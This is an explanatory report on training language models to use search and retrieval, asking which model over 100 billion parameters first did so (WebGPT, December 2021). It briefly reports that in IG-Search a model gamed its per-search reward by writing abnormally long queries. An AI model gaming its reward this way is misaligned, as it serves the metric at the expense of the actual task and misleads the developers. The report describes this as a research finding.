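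The ELI5 results also show what training added to a model of this size. Gopher scored 20.7% when prompted to write its own quotations. Fine-tuning raised the score for a single answer to 36.4%, reinforcement learning raised it to 46.3%, and choosing the best of 16 answers raised it to 66.9%. But a prompted version scored 42.1% when software selected the passage most similar to the answer as evidence. The 46.3% score exceeds that by less than the margin of error, and most of the clear improvement over the prompted version came from choosing among 16 answers.

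GopherCite showed no improvement in truthfulness on TruthfulQA. A quotation can support a false answer if it comes from an unreliable page or describes a fictional world. The reward model also could not detect a quotation taken out of context, because it was given only the quotation from the page. Menick and colleagues designed it this way so that it would judge the same material as a human reader.

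### From demonstrations to rewards

The training methods of these three systems are now mainly of historical interest. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) describes the methods that followed. Some researchers prompted models to alternate between reasoning and searching, as in ReAct and IRCoT. Others fine-tuned models on high-quality examples of searches, as in Toolformer and Self-RAG, but these examples were hard to produce in large numbers. Since 2025, a common approach has been to reward the model during training for reaching the right final answer, without prescribing how it searches. This requires questions with known answers, which are plentiful, but no example searches.

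Two research groups described this approach in March 2025. *ReSearch* (2025) used reinforcement learning without any examples of reasoning steps to imitate. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also started without demonstrations and described its training procedure in detail. It adapted the method behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose developers rewarded correct final answers but did not give it a search tool.

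Training begins with a short instruction. It tells the model to reason inside one pair of markers, put any search query inside a second pair and put its final answer inside a third. An episode then runs as follows:

1. The model writes until it completes a query or an answer.
2. After a query, the software runs the search and adds the top three passages to the text, inside markers of their own. The model continues from there.
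3. After an answer, the episode ends.
4. If the model has written neither, the software inserts a sentence telling it to rethink.

The model can take at most four such actions. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. It doesn't depend on how many searches the model made or how good they were.

Jin and colleagues used models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and trained the two smaller ones on one machine with eight GPUs. The search tool ran live during training but, unlike WebGPT's, it searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018.

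### The objective

Let x be a question, R the search engine and y the full record of an episode, including the retrieved passages. The model with weights θ assigns probabilities π_θ, and a copy from before training assigns π_ref. Jin and colleagues look for the weights that maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β · D_KL[π_θ(y|x;R) ‖ π_ref(y|x;R)]

The first term is the average reward, which here is the share of questions answered correctly. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. It serves as a penalty, as in WebGPT, but a weak one at β = 0.001.

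The search engine's only role in this expression is to add text to y. Training doesn't depend on how the engine works, so the method can use any search tool.

Maximizing the average reward takes a rule for deciding which behavior to encourage. PPO trains a second network to predict how well an episode will go and rewards the model for beating the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many later projects adopted, does without that network. It has the model answer the same question G times and compares each response with the others. With the search engine added, the quantity to maximize is

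J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ_t I_{i,t} · min(ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i) ] − β · D_KL

A_i is the advantage of response i, meaning how much better it did than its group. The ratio ρ_{i,t} is the probability that the updated model gives to token t of that response, divided by the probability it gave before the update. Training increases J by raising ρ when the advantage is positive and lowering it when the advantage is negative. The clip function removes the incentive to move ρ more than ε, set to 0.2, away from 1, so that one lucky episode can't alter the model too much.

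The mask I_{i,t} is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for tokens that came from the search engine, and n_i is the number of tokens that the model wrote. The mask leaves retrieved text out of the loss. The model's next words still depend on the retrieved passages, but training does not make it more or less likely to produce those passages. Without the mask, a correct answer would make the model more likely to reproduce whatever Wikipedia text came before it. With PPO and the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without it.

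### One episode, with numbers

Jin and colleagues show how a trained model answered the question "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" The model first searched for the fragrance and found that the singer was Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It ran a third, unnecessary search for the location of McComb before giving the correct answer. A model trained in the same way but without a search tool wrongly identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

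Suppose that during training the model produces this response and four others, which is the group size Jin and colleagues used in their main GRPO runs. The group's average reward is 2/5 = 0.4, and the advantage in the table is each response's reward minus that average.

| Response | Searches | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +0.6 |
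| 3 | 0 | Houston | 0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 2 | McComb | 0 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 4 | none | 0 | −0.4 |

GRPO implementations commonly also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.49, which would make the advantages +1.22 and −0.82 but leave the direction of each change the same.

Training now makes every word the model wrote in responses 1 and 2 more likely and every word it wrote in the other three less likely. If the word "Britney" in the second query of response 1 had a probability of 0.20, the objective rewards raising it only as far as 0.24 in this update. Over many questions, searching before answering gives more correct answers than guessing, so the model learns to search more. Response length fell during the first 100 steps, as the model dropped filler words, and then grew as it made more searches.

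The example also shows that the signal is crude. The unnecessary third search in response 1 gets the same credit as the two useful ones. The two good searches in response 4 get a penalty because the answer left out the state. If all five responses had been right, or all five wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

GRPO learned faster than PPO in these experiments but was less stable, and its reward sometimes collapsed after many steps. Jin and colleagues made PPO their default, so their main results, including those below, come from PPO.

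### What training adds to prompting

The most useful test in *Search-R1* compares a trained model with the same model prompted to search. The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of factual questions for the version of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model tuned to follow instructions. All the methods with retrieval used the same search system and copy of Wikipedia.

| Method | Trained in these experiments | Accuracy |
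|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | no | 18.1% |
| Prompted to search while reasoning (Search-o1) | no | 20.6% |
| Prompted to alternate reasoning and retrieval (IRCoT) | no | 23.9% |
| One automatic search with the user's question | no | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | yes | 27.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with search | yes | 38.5% |

Letting a model direct its own searches before it was trained to do so worked worse than searching once with the question as written. After training, a model that directed its own searches beat the single automatic search by 8.1 points and the better of the two prompted methods by 14.6. This is good evidence that a model of this size needs training to search well.

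Some of that gain has little to do with search. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two of the seven test sets, and the exact-match reward trains a model to give short answers in the expected form. Reinforcement learning without search raised accuracy by 9 points over direct answering, perhaps partly for that reason. But the model trained with search also did better on test sets it had not been trained on. On Bamboogle, whose questions require combining several facts, it scored 36.8%, compared with 29.6% for the best untrained method.

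*Search-R1* reports a 41% relative improvement over earlier retrieval methods for the 7-billion-parameter model. This figure compares the base version, which had no instruction tuning and scored 43.1% after training, with the instruction-tuned version using one automatic search. If the instruction-tuned version is used for both, the improvement is about 27%.

The gain grew with model size. For the instruction-tuned versions, training added 5.5 points over the best untrained method at 3 billion parameters, 8.1 at 7 billion and 12.3 at 14 billion. Three sizes are not enough to project the trend to 100 billion, and a much stronger model might already search competently with prompting alone.

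Besides writing queries, a model doing long search tasks has to condense the text it accumulates. *KARL* (2026) describes training an existing model, GLM 4.5 Air, on such tasks with reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the trained and untrained versions separately as searcher and as condenser. The score was 0.44 with the untrained model in both roles, 0.46 with the trained model only searching, 0.54 with it only condensing, and 0.57 with it doing both. Most of the improvement came from condensing the retrieved text better. Replacing the search tool's embedding model, which turns text into vectors, made almost no difference, so the trained model had not simply adapted to one retriever.

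*SE-Search* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It added a step to Search-R1 in which the model cleans up its memory of what it has found, and accuracy on Bamboogle rose by 9.1 points. Giving a model more text can also lower its accuracy. Jin and colleagues found an average accuracy of 40.0% with five passages per search, compared with 43.1% with three.

### Rewarding individual searches

Several projects from 2026 try to fix the crude credit assignment in the fragrance example by judging the searches as well as the answer. *SmartSearch* (2026) does this in three training stages. The first uses example search records filtered for query quality, which worked better than filtering only for correct final answers, even with 60% of the data. The second trains on preferences between records, and the third uses reinforcement learning. Some newer methods have thus returned to demonstrations and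 preferences, in much the same order as in WebGPT, with reinforcement learning at the end.

Rewarding each search can cause new problems. *IG-Search* (2026) gives each search a bonus or penalty based on how much information it adds. With the penalties at full strength, the model searched less and less. In another variant, it got larger bonuses by writing abnormally long queries, which made retrieval worse.

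## What separates trained retrieval from a tool added afterwards?

A chatbot trained to search looks much like one connected to a search engine afterwards, since both send queries and cite pages. The strict, middle and loose readings separate such systems by the stage at which retrieval is introduced. Gao, Xiong and colleagues (2023) divide the research in much the same way in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* sorts individual models by stage, placing REALM, RETRO and Atlas under pretraining, RAG under fine-tuning, and the earlier method kNN-LM under inference, meaning the use of a finished model.

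### The readings, stated exactly

All three readings involve the same event. Software takes the text that a model is working on, or a query based on it, fetches matching information from a store outside the model's weights, and adds that information to what the model processes. The readings differ in when this has to happen:

- On the strict reading, it happens during pretraining, and the developer updates the language model's weights on the predictions that follow.
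- On the middle reading, it happens during any stage of training, and the developer updates the language model's weights on what the model does with the information.
- On the loose reading, it happens while the model is in use, whether or not anyone trained the model for it.

A method can qualify even if it trains only some of the model's weights. DeepMind's Retro-fitting froze the original weights and trained only new layers, but it qualifies because those layers became part of the language model. Training with retrieval can also start from an existing model. According to *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, REALM started from a pretrained BERT and Atlas from a pretrained T5. Requiring retrieval from the first training step would exclude both of these standard examples of pretraining with retrieval. It therefore makes sense to accept continued pretraining,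 as with Nvidia's Retro 48B, as long as the model is still learning to predict general text.

The strict reading fits how people usually talk about large models. "OpenAI trained a model with 175 billion parameters" normally means that OpenAI pretrained one, since pretraining takes nearly all the computing. Someone asked when a developer will train a model of that size to use retrieval could easily picture a single training run that both produces the model and teaches it retrieval. But this reading would exclude WebGPT. Contractors spent thousands of hours showing a 175-billion-parameter model how to browse, so it would be odd to deny that OpenAI trained it to use a browser.

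On the middle reading, "trained to" has its everyday meaning, which requires that someone taught the skill but not that it was taught from the start. A nurse trained to use an ultrasound scanner, for example, had years of general schooling first.

The middle reading fits the question's wording best. Under the loose reading, the word "trained" would add nothing. There are still two arguments for the loose reading. Putting search results in a finished model's prompt gives users fresher answers and sources to check without changing its weights, and those benefits are the reasons for wanting a date at all. Researchers also call such arrangements retrieval-augmented models.

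### Three tests and their blind spots

A resolver needs evidence that a developer taught a model to use retrieval, and three tests could provide it. The training-record test checks whether the developer updated the weights on inputs or episodes that contained retrieved text. The same-passages test gives the same retrieved passages to the trained model and to a copy without the retrieval training, and checks whether the trained model performs better. The removal test takes retrieval away from both models and checks whether the trained model's performance drops more.

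The two behavioral tests are easy to write down. Let S(M,R) be the score of model M with retrieved passages and S(M,0) its score without them. With T for the trained model and O for the ordinary one, T passes the same-passages test if

S(T,R) > S(O,R)

and the removal test if

S(T,R) − S(T,0) > S(O,R) − S(O,0)

The training-record test comes closest to the middle reading, but it doesn't measure whether the training worked. A developer could pass by including one batch of search results that the model learned to ignore. A developer could also unintentionally train a model on retrieved text, because a web crawl may contain transcripts of people using search assistants. Outsiders can apply the test only if the developer publishes how it trained the model.

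The same-passages test requires a matched copy of the model, which outsiders rarely have. Even when a copy is available, retrieval training may improve scores for reasons other than better use of the passages. Part of Search-R1's gain, for example, probably came from learning to give short answers in the expected form. The test can also miss real training, because a very capable model may already use passages so well that training adds little.

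The removal test can miss trained retrieval in a model that learns facts and search skills together, since the model may do well with or without retrieval. It can also give a false positive, because switching off a component can hurt a model that never retrieved anything external, as in DeepSeek's experiments with learned tables, described below.

### Frozen models

Pasting documents into the prompt of a frozen model is the simplest case. This updates no weights, so the model fails the training-record test. It also fails the other two tests, because the trained model and the untrained copy are the same model. It counts only under the loose reading. The difference from trained retrieval can be large. In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, retrieved neighbors raised RETRO's accuracy on knowledge-heavy tasks, while adding the same kind of neighbors to an ordinary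 GPT model at inference could lower its accuracy.

kNN-LM looks more like a new kind of model. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a finished language model over a collection of text and saved an entry for every token. Each entry holds the vector that the model computed for the preceding text, and the word that came next. When the model later has to predict a word, the system finds the 1,024 entries with the closest vectors and turns their saved words into a second set of probabilities, with closer entries counting for more. It then mixes the two:

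p(y|x) = λ p_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y|x)

Suppose the model gives "Honolulu" a probability of 10% as the next word, and the neighbors give it 50%. With λ at 0.25, the value that worked best on Wikipedia articles, the final probability is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10%, or 20%.

kNN-LM cut perplexity on the Wikitext103 test from 18.65 to 16.12. In another experiment, a model trained on 100 million tokens and allowed to search 3 billion reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion. Khandelwal and colleagues stress that the method involves no additional training. They tuned λ on separate data, but λ is one setting in the surrounding software, and the language model's weights did not change. kNN-LM therefore meets only the loose reading.

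Removing a component to see what it contributed can also overstate its contribution. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) found that combining two of the model's own internal representations could recover 55% of the improvement from retrieval without retrieving anything. Someone who switched off the datastore and saw perplexity rise would wrongly credit the whole difference to the retrieved text.

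REPLUG is harder, because something does learn. In *REPLUG* (2023), Shi, Min and colleagues treated the language model as a sealed box and trained only the retriever. One reason was practical. Developers offered many of the largest models only through an interface, and fine-tuning an open one, BLOOM-176B, took 72 GPUs at about $15,000 each, or over a million dollars of hardware. REPLUG puts each retrieved document d in front of the input x separately, runs the model on each combination, and averages the predictions:

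p(y|x) = Σ_d λ(d,x) p(y|d,x)

The weights λ(d,x) are larger for documents that are more similar to the input.

To train the retriever, the researchers took 800,000 passages of 256 tokens and used the first half of each as a query. For each of the 20 documents retrieved, they measured the probability that a language model assigned to the second half when given that document. These probabilities gave a distribution Q over the documents, with more weight on those that made the second half more likely. They then adjusted the retriever to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(P_R ‖ Q) between its own distribution, P_R, and Q.

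The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, had a prediction error on the Pile of 0.80 bits per byte alone, 0.77 with an off-the-shelf retriever and 0.75 with the trained one. The large model was identical in all three cases, and the last improvement came from the trained retriever giving it better documents. Someone applying the same-passages test carelessly would mistake that improvement for a sign that the large model had been trained. The large model had no part even in training the retriever, because the training signal came from Curie, a GPT-3 version with 6.7 billion parameters.

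*REPLUG* claims to be the first work to show that retrieval lowers perplexity and improves in-context learning in models above 100 billion parameters. A hurried resolver could mistake this for the milestone, but it would count only if the question asked about a trained *system* rather than a trained *language model*.

### Retrieval that only sorts the training data

During pretraining, developers normally fill a model's context window with unrelated documents placed end to end. *In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) instead used a retriever to put related documents next to each other. The retriever found the ten nearest neighbors of each of 235 million web documents. An algorithm then ordered the documents by moving from each one to its most similar unvisited neighbor, so every document appeared exactly once. The search took 6 hours on 32 GPUs and finished before pretraining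 began. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model took 9 days on 128 GPUs.

The researchers compared this with the usual random order and with a method that places each document next to its retrieved neighbors and allows documents to repeat. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, without and with passages retrieved from an outside collection such as Wikipedia.

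| Pretraining data | Natural Questions, without | with | Gain | TriviaQA, without | with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 17.0 | 28.5 | +11.5 | 49.3 | 48.1 | −1.2 |
| Documents with neighbors, repeats allowed | 13.5 | 20.1 | +6.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | +3.0 |
| Related documents in sequence, no repeats | 17.0 | 32.2 | +15.2 | 48.0 | 51.6 | +3.6 |

In-Context Pretraining passes both behavioral tests. Its model beats the ordinary one on both question sets when given passages, and its accuracy drops more when they are removed. On a literal view, it also passes the training-record test, because a retriever helped choose the text in each context window. But the model was trained on the same documents as the ordinary one, in a different order. The retriever added no information to any training example, and the finished model cannot look anything up. The method therefore fails the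 definition that all three readings share. If someone added search to the finished model, the loose reading would accept it.

The method with repeats is closer to real retrieval pretraining, because it adds fetched documents to each training context. It satisfies the strict reading but fails the same-passages test on both question sets. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little variety because popular documents kept reappearing. A model trained badly to use retrieval has still been trained to use it. The behavioral tests are therefore useful supporting evidence when the training record is missing, but they shouldn't override a record that exists.

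### Search as one tool among many

Developers also train models to call outside functions in general. The software describes the available tools in the prompt, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the software returns a result. Search may be one of several tools, along with a calculator, a calendar and a program for running code.

A model meets the middle reading if some of its training episodes included search results and the developer updated the weights on what the model wrote next. Search can be only part of the training. Google trained LaMDA to use search, for example, even though its toolset also contained a calculator and a translator.

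Two variants fall short of trained retrieval. In one, each training example ends once the model has written its request. This trains the model to request information but not to use it. In the other, the developer trains the model only with tools such as a calculator, and a customer connects a search engine later. The model may search well because it has learned the general format, but retrieval was still added afterwards. Telling these variants apart takes a fairly detailed description of the training data, more than a statement like "we trained the model to use tools."

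### Lookup tables inside the model

Some recent models do look things up during pretraining, in a table that is itself part of the model. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced a few of a model's ordinary layers with such tables. Each table entry has two vectors, a key and a value. The model turns the current token into a query vector q, finds the set I of keys that match it best, and adds up their values in proportion to how well they match:

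s = softmax(K_I q), y = s V_I

The largest table has about 67 million entries, too many to compare with every query. The researchers used a shortcut from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). They split each key into two halves with 8,192 possible values each, which combine into about 67 million keys. The model searches the two lists of halves, then only the combinations of the best matches from each.

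The method works much like RETRO's search for neighbors, but its keys and values are weights. They start without content, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. No entry contains a passage that anyone could read or replace.

Engram, a DeepSeek module described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler lookup. It applies a fixed formula to the last two tokens, and separately to the last three, to get row numbers in a table. It then fetches the vectors in those rows and scales them by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when the vectors don't fit the context. The gate is high at the end of familiar phrases such as "Princess of Wales".

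Cheng and colleagues then switched off the table's output in a trained model with 27 billion parameters. Scores on tests of factual knowledge fell to between 29% and 44% of their former level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81–93%. Part of the drop may have occurred because the network was never trained with the output off. Still, under the removal test, this model would count as heavily dependent on retrieval.

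Engram complicates the same-passages test as well. The researchers stopped training an Engram model early so that its pretraining loss matched that of a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size. When both models had to find several planted facts in a long text, the Engram model scored 97.0 and the other scored 84.2. A model with such a table may therefore make better use of supplied passages without any training in retrieval, so the test has to compare two copies with the same architecture.

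The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Cheng and colleagues call the lookups "retrieval" and once refer to "accessing external knowledge explicitly", but they also describe the table as the main store of the model's parametric knowledge, meaning knowledge held in its weights. In their review of earlier work, they separate trained memories of this kind from systems like REALM and RETRO, whose stores people can edit without retraining.

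That suggests a simple check, which none of the three tests provides, of whether the model can use new documents added to its store without further training. kNN-LM passes this check. When Khandelwal and colleagues gave a model trained on Wikipedia a datastore built from books, its perplexity on other books fell from 34.84 to 20.47. Learned tables fail because changing a fact in them requires more training or direct edits to the weights, as it does elsewhere in the network.

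### Verdicts on the hard cases

The verdicts below leave size aside and cover only the retrieval condition.

| Case | Strict | Middle | Loose | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with documents in its prompt | no | no | yes | no weights changed |
| kNN-LM | no | no | yes | retrieval came after training |
| REPLUG | no | no | yes | only the retriever learned |
| In-Context Pretraining | no | no | only if someone adds search | retrieval changed the order of the data and added nothing |
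| Pretraining on documents with their retrieved neighbors | yes | yes | yes | fetched text was part of the training input |
| Function-calling training that includes search results | no | yes | yes | weights changed on episodes with retrieved text |
| Function-calling training without search results | no | no | only if someone adds search | the model never practiced using retrieved text |
| Memory Layers and Engram | no | no | only if someone adds search | the store is part of the weights |

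### What counts toward 100 billion parameters?

A mixture-of-experts model such as GLaM can have more than 100 billion parameters in total but use fewer than 100 billion for each token (its active parameters). The total measures how much a model can store, and developers tend to name models after it. DeepSeek's MoE-27B, for example, has 26.7 billion parameters in total and uses 3.8 billion per token. The active count is a better guide to the computing needed for each token. In some of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues kept the total at ten times the active count. A model with that ratio would need a trillion parameters in total to use 100 billion per token.

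A question that says "parameters" without qualification most naturally means total parameters. Counting methods still differ slightly. Cheng and colleagues leave out the vocabulary vectors in one of their definitions, but these came to only about 0.3 billion parameters in their models, so the difference would matter only for a model very close to the threshold.

Total parameter count is a much weaker guide to what a model can do when it includes a learned table. Berges and colleagues list one model at 138.7 billion parameters, nearly all of them in its memory table. The base model has only 1.3 billion. With the table, it scored 20.8 on Natural Questions and 62.1 on TriviaQA, somewhat below the 25.1 and 64.0 of Meta's Llama 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters.

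Leaving the table out of the total is still hard to justify. To build Engram-27B, DeepSeek replaced 17 of MoE-27B's 72 routed experts with a table that has the same number of parameters. If the total includes experts that go unused, it should also include the table's unused rows. Someone who finds it absurd to count those rows has a good reason to write the question in terms of active parameters.

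But the table has to be a trained part of the model. Cheng and colleagues also attached a table of 100 billion parameters to models of 4 and 8 billion, but only to measure speed. The table, kept in the computer's ordinary memory, slowed the models by at most 2.8%. They report no test scores for these combinations, so the experiment is not evidence that anyone trained a useful model of that size.

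Like RAG's search index, an external datastore should not count toward a model's parameters. kNN-LM's datastore for Wikitext103 has 103 million entries, each with a vector of 1,024 numbers, or about 105 billion numbers in total. Counting them as parameters would put a model with 247 million parameters over the 100 billion threshold in 2019. Khandelwal and colleagues list the same 247 million trainable parameters with and without the datastore.

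A learned table can be double-counted, as part of the model and as an external store. The model in Memory Layers would meet the strict reading only if its table were counted both ways. It has 1.3 billion parameters if the table is an external store, and 138.7 billion but no external retrieval if the table is part of the model.

If a system uses one model with 60 billion parameters to write queries and another of the same size to write answers, the total is 120 billion, but neither model reaches 100 billion. Running one model many times doesn't increase its size either. REPLUG ran GPT-3 on ten documents for each prediction and still lists the model at 175 billion parameters, without adding the retriever. It is reasonable to add components together when the developer trained them as one network that produces a single prediction, as with the experts in a mixture-of-experts model or the retrieval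 encoder in RETRO.

Adding an encoder can push a model past 100 billion parameters. It took Nvidia's model from 43 to 48 billion, and the same proportional increase would take a model of 90 billion just past 100 billion. Since a developer may later remove the encoder, as Nvidia's researchers did in one test, the count should include all the parameters the model had during training with retrieval.

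| Component | Example | Count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts not used for the current token | GLaM, 1.2 trillion in total and 95 billion active | yes, unless the question specifies active parameters |
| Learned memory table | Memory Layers, 138.7 billion with the table and 1.3 billion without | yes, but then it is not an external store |
| External datastore | kNN-LM, about 105 billion stored numbers | no |
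| Encoder trained as part of the network | Retro 48B, 48 billion with it and 43 billion without | yes |
| Separately trained retriever | REPLUG | no |
| A second language model in the same system | two models of 60 billion each | no |

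## Which models of at least 100 billion parameters have met the milestone, and when?

The earliest documented model to meet the milestone is WebGPT, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to browse the web. OpenAI described it in December 2021, which is the answer to the question on the middle reading. Google followed with LaMDA in January 2022 and DeepMind with GopherCite in March.

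Other developers have trained large models to use retrieval since then. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Meta chatbot with 175 billion parameters that decides when to search the internet. Cohere released Command R+, with 104 billion parameters, in 2024, and Cohere Labs' model card, *c4ai-command-r-plus*, describes training it to answer from retrieved documents. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models trained to use a browsing tool, the larger of which has more than 100 billion parameters.

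The evidence is less complete for three other large models. The Chinese company Moonshot describes on the Kimi website how it trained Kimi K2 to use tools. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes training in tool use, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives results from a web-browsing test.

| Model | First public | Total parameters | Active parameters | Where retrieval entered training | Document | Readings met |
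|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (OpenAI) | December 2021 | 175 billion | all | fine-tuning | Nakano and colleagues | middle, loose |
| LaMDA (Google) | January 2022 | 137 billion | all | fine-tuning | Thoppilan and colleagues | middle, loose |
| GopherCite (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 280 billion | all | fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Menick and colleagues | middle, loose |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | August 2022 | 175 billion | all | fine-tuning | Shuster and colleagues | middle, loose |
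| Command R+ (Cohere) | April 2024 | 104 billion | all | fine-tuning on examples and preferences | Cohere Labs | middle, loose |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | tool use in post-training, search unconfirmed | Kimi | middle unconfirmed |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | post-training | OpenAI | middle, loose |
| A.X K2 (SKT) | August 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | tool use in reinforcement learning, search unconfirmed | *A.X K2 Technical Report* | middle unconfirmed |
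| K2-Horizon | 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | unconfirmed | *K2-Horizon* | loose, middle unconfirmed |

The first five models are dense, so they would also meet a threshold based on active parameters. None of the four mixture-of-experts models would meet it, but the date of the milestone would stay the same.

### Was WebGPT the first?

Before OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020, the largest dense model had about 17 billion parameters. Any model that met the milestone before WebGPT therefore probably did so in the 19 months between GPT-3 and WebGPT.

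By the end of that period, Meta had already trained a model, BlenderBot 2 (2021), to search the internet. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) lists it at 2.7 billion parameters, with a separate network of 400 million to write the queries. Together they have about a thirtieth of the required number of parameters.

The researchers who built the next large models had good reason to mention any predecessor of similar size. Thoppilan and colleagues review RAG, REALM, Fusion-in-Decoder and RETRO alongside WebGPT, and Shuster and colleagues describe a progression from BlenderBot 2 to WebGPT and LaMDA. None of the systems they list from before WebGPT comes near 100 billion parameters. This is fairly good evidence that no published model of that size was trained to use retrieval before WebGPT, though it can't rule out unpublished models inside companies.

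The order in which developers trained these models is less certain than the order in which they published. Thoppilan and colleagues cite WebGPT, so they finished their paper after the WebGPT paper came out, but they may have trained LaMDA earlier. Menick and colleagues write that WebGPT and LaMDA both appeared while GopherCite was still in development. If the question asked when a developer *finished training* such a model, the answer might be some months earlier, and the model might be LaMDA.

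The exact parameter threshold matters much less. A threshold of 50 or 150 billion would give the same date as 100 billion. With a threshold of 200 billion, the first model to qualify would be GopherCite, three months later.

### BlenderBot 3: learning when to search

Meta built BlenderBot 3 by fine-tuning OPT-175B, an ordinary language model it had already released, to do several jobs. A code in the input tells the model which job to do. Given the latest message, the model first outputs "do search" or "do not search". If it decides to search, it writes a query, which the software sends to the search engine Mojeek. The model then reads the results, copies out a relevant passage, and writes a reply using that passage and the conversation so far.

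BlenderBot 3 also has a second store, which holds short notes from earlier in the conversation. For example, it can turn a remark about a black cat into the note "I have a black cat" and look that up later. These notes are text stored outside the weights, so looking them up is also a form of retrieval.

Each job needed its own training examples. To teach the model when to search, Shuster and colleagues used factual questions as examples of "do search". They also used recorded conversations in which people could consult documents, and labeled each turn by whether the person had done so. For chat without such records, they used a cruder rule and labeled a turn "do search" whenever the context named an entity. To teach the model to write queries, they used examples from people who had searched the internet during conversations.

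To discourage invention, the passage the model copied out had to consist of words from the retrieved documents. One large question-answering collection, MS MARCO, had freely written answers, so the researchers replaced each with the most similar sentence from its documents. They discarded examples without a close enough match, keeping 281,658 of 808,731.

BlenderBot 3 therefore meets the middle reading more fully than GopherCite, which learned to use search results but not to request them. Outsiders can also check it more easily, because Meta released the model's weights and let adults in the United States talk to the chatbot on a public website. Shuster and colleagues describe Gopher as inaccessible and note that Google had not released LaMDA. If a question required downloadable weights or public access, the answer would probably be August 2022.

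Outsiders can run the same-passages test on BlenderBot 3 and OPT-175B because both are available, which is true of few other models. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* compares BlenderBot 3 with OPT-175B, prompted both with and without examples. Retrieval training alone would not explain a difference between the two, because Meta also fine-tuned BlenderBot 3 on general conversation and safety.

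### Command R+: answering from supplied documents

Cohere released Command R+ on 4 April 2024. Willison (2024) recorded the release that day in *4th April 2024*, an entry on his link blog, and noted that Cohere had fine-tuned the model for both tool use and retrieval.

According to Cohere Labs, the developer trained the model to work from a list of retrieved snippets, typically 100 to 400 words each. By default, the model predicts which snippets are relevant, predicts which ones it will cite, writes an answer, and then repeats the answer with citations inserted. In the model card's example, a user asks for the biggest penguin in the world. The model's answer combines facts from two snippets, that emperor penguins grow up to 122 cm tall and that they live only in Antarctica, and marks which document each came from.

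Cohere Labs also trained Command R+ to choose among tools and answer from their results. The model card's example tool is an internet search, and the model learned to select a special "directly answer" tool when no other tool is needed. According to the card, departing from the prompt format used in training may reduce performance, as one would expect of a skill learned from examples in that format.

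Command R+'s training on snippets is enough for the middle reading, even if its tool training included no real searches, because Cohere Labs describes the snippet training as preparation for the final step of retrieval-augmented generation. The model's size is more open to dispute. It has 104 billion parameters, only 4 billion above the threshold, so a resolver who counted parameters in an unusual way could exclude it.

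### Large models from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to use a browsing tool during post-training, as part of the reinforcement learning that also taught it to reason at length. The tool can search and open pages, which gives the model access to information from after its knowledge cutoff of June 2024, 14 months before its release. OpenAI trained the model to work with and without the tool, and the system prompt determines which tools it has.

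With tools, gpt-oss-120b correctly answered 19.0% of the questions in HLE, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 14.9% without them. The tools include a Python environment as well as search, so the gain can't be attributed to search alone. The comparison also doesn't show how much training the model to use tools contributed.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 to use tools, but that may not be enough to meet the milestone. The company says on the Kimi website that it had agents work through tasks in simulated environments with simulated users. A language model then graded the results against written criteria, and Moonshot selected good runs as training data. Kimi K2 meets the middle reading if one of the simulated tools fetched text from real documents. But a simulator can also make up its search results, in which case the model would have practiced making searches without any software fetching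 anything from an outside store.

The South Korean company SKT used reinforcement learning to improve A.X K2's tool use, instruction following and safety. The model leads on tests including τ²-Bench Telecom, which simulates customer service for a phone company. A model can learn to look up an account or change a setting without practicing document search, so neither the training description nor the test result is enough to show that A.X K2 met the milestone.

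The evidence for *K2-Horizon* concerns what the finished model can do rather than how it was trained. People can use it with web search, so it meets the loose reading. It scored not far behind the leading open-weight models on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. That score makes it plausible that the model was trained to search, but a model with 375 billion parameters might browse that well through prompting alone.

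### Models of unknown size

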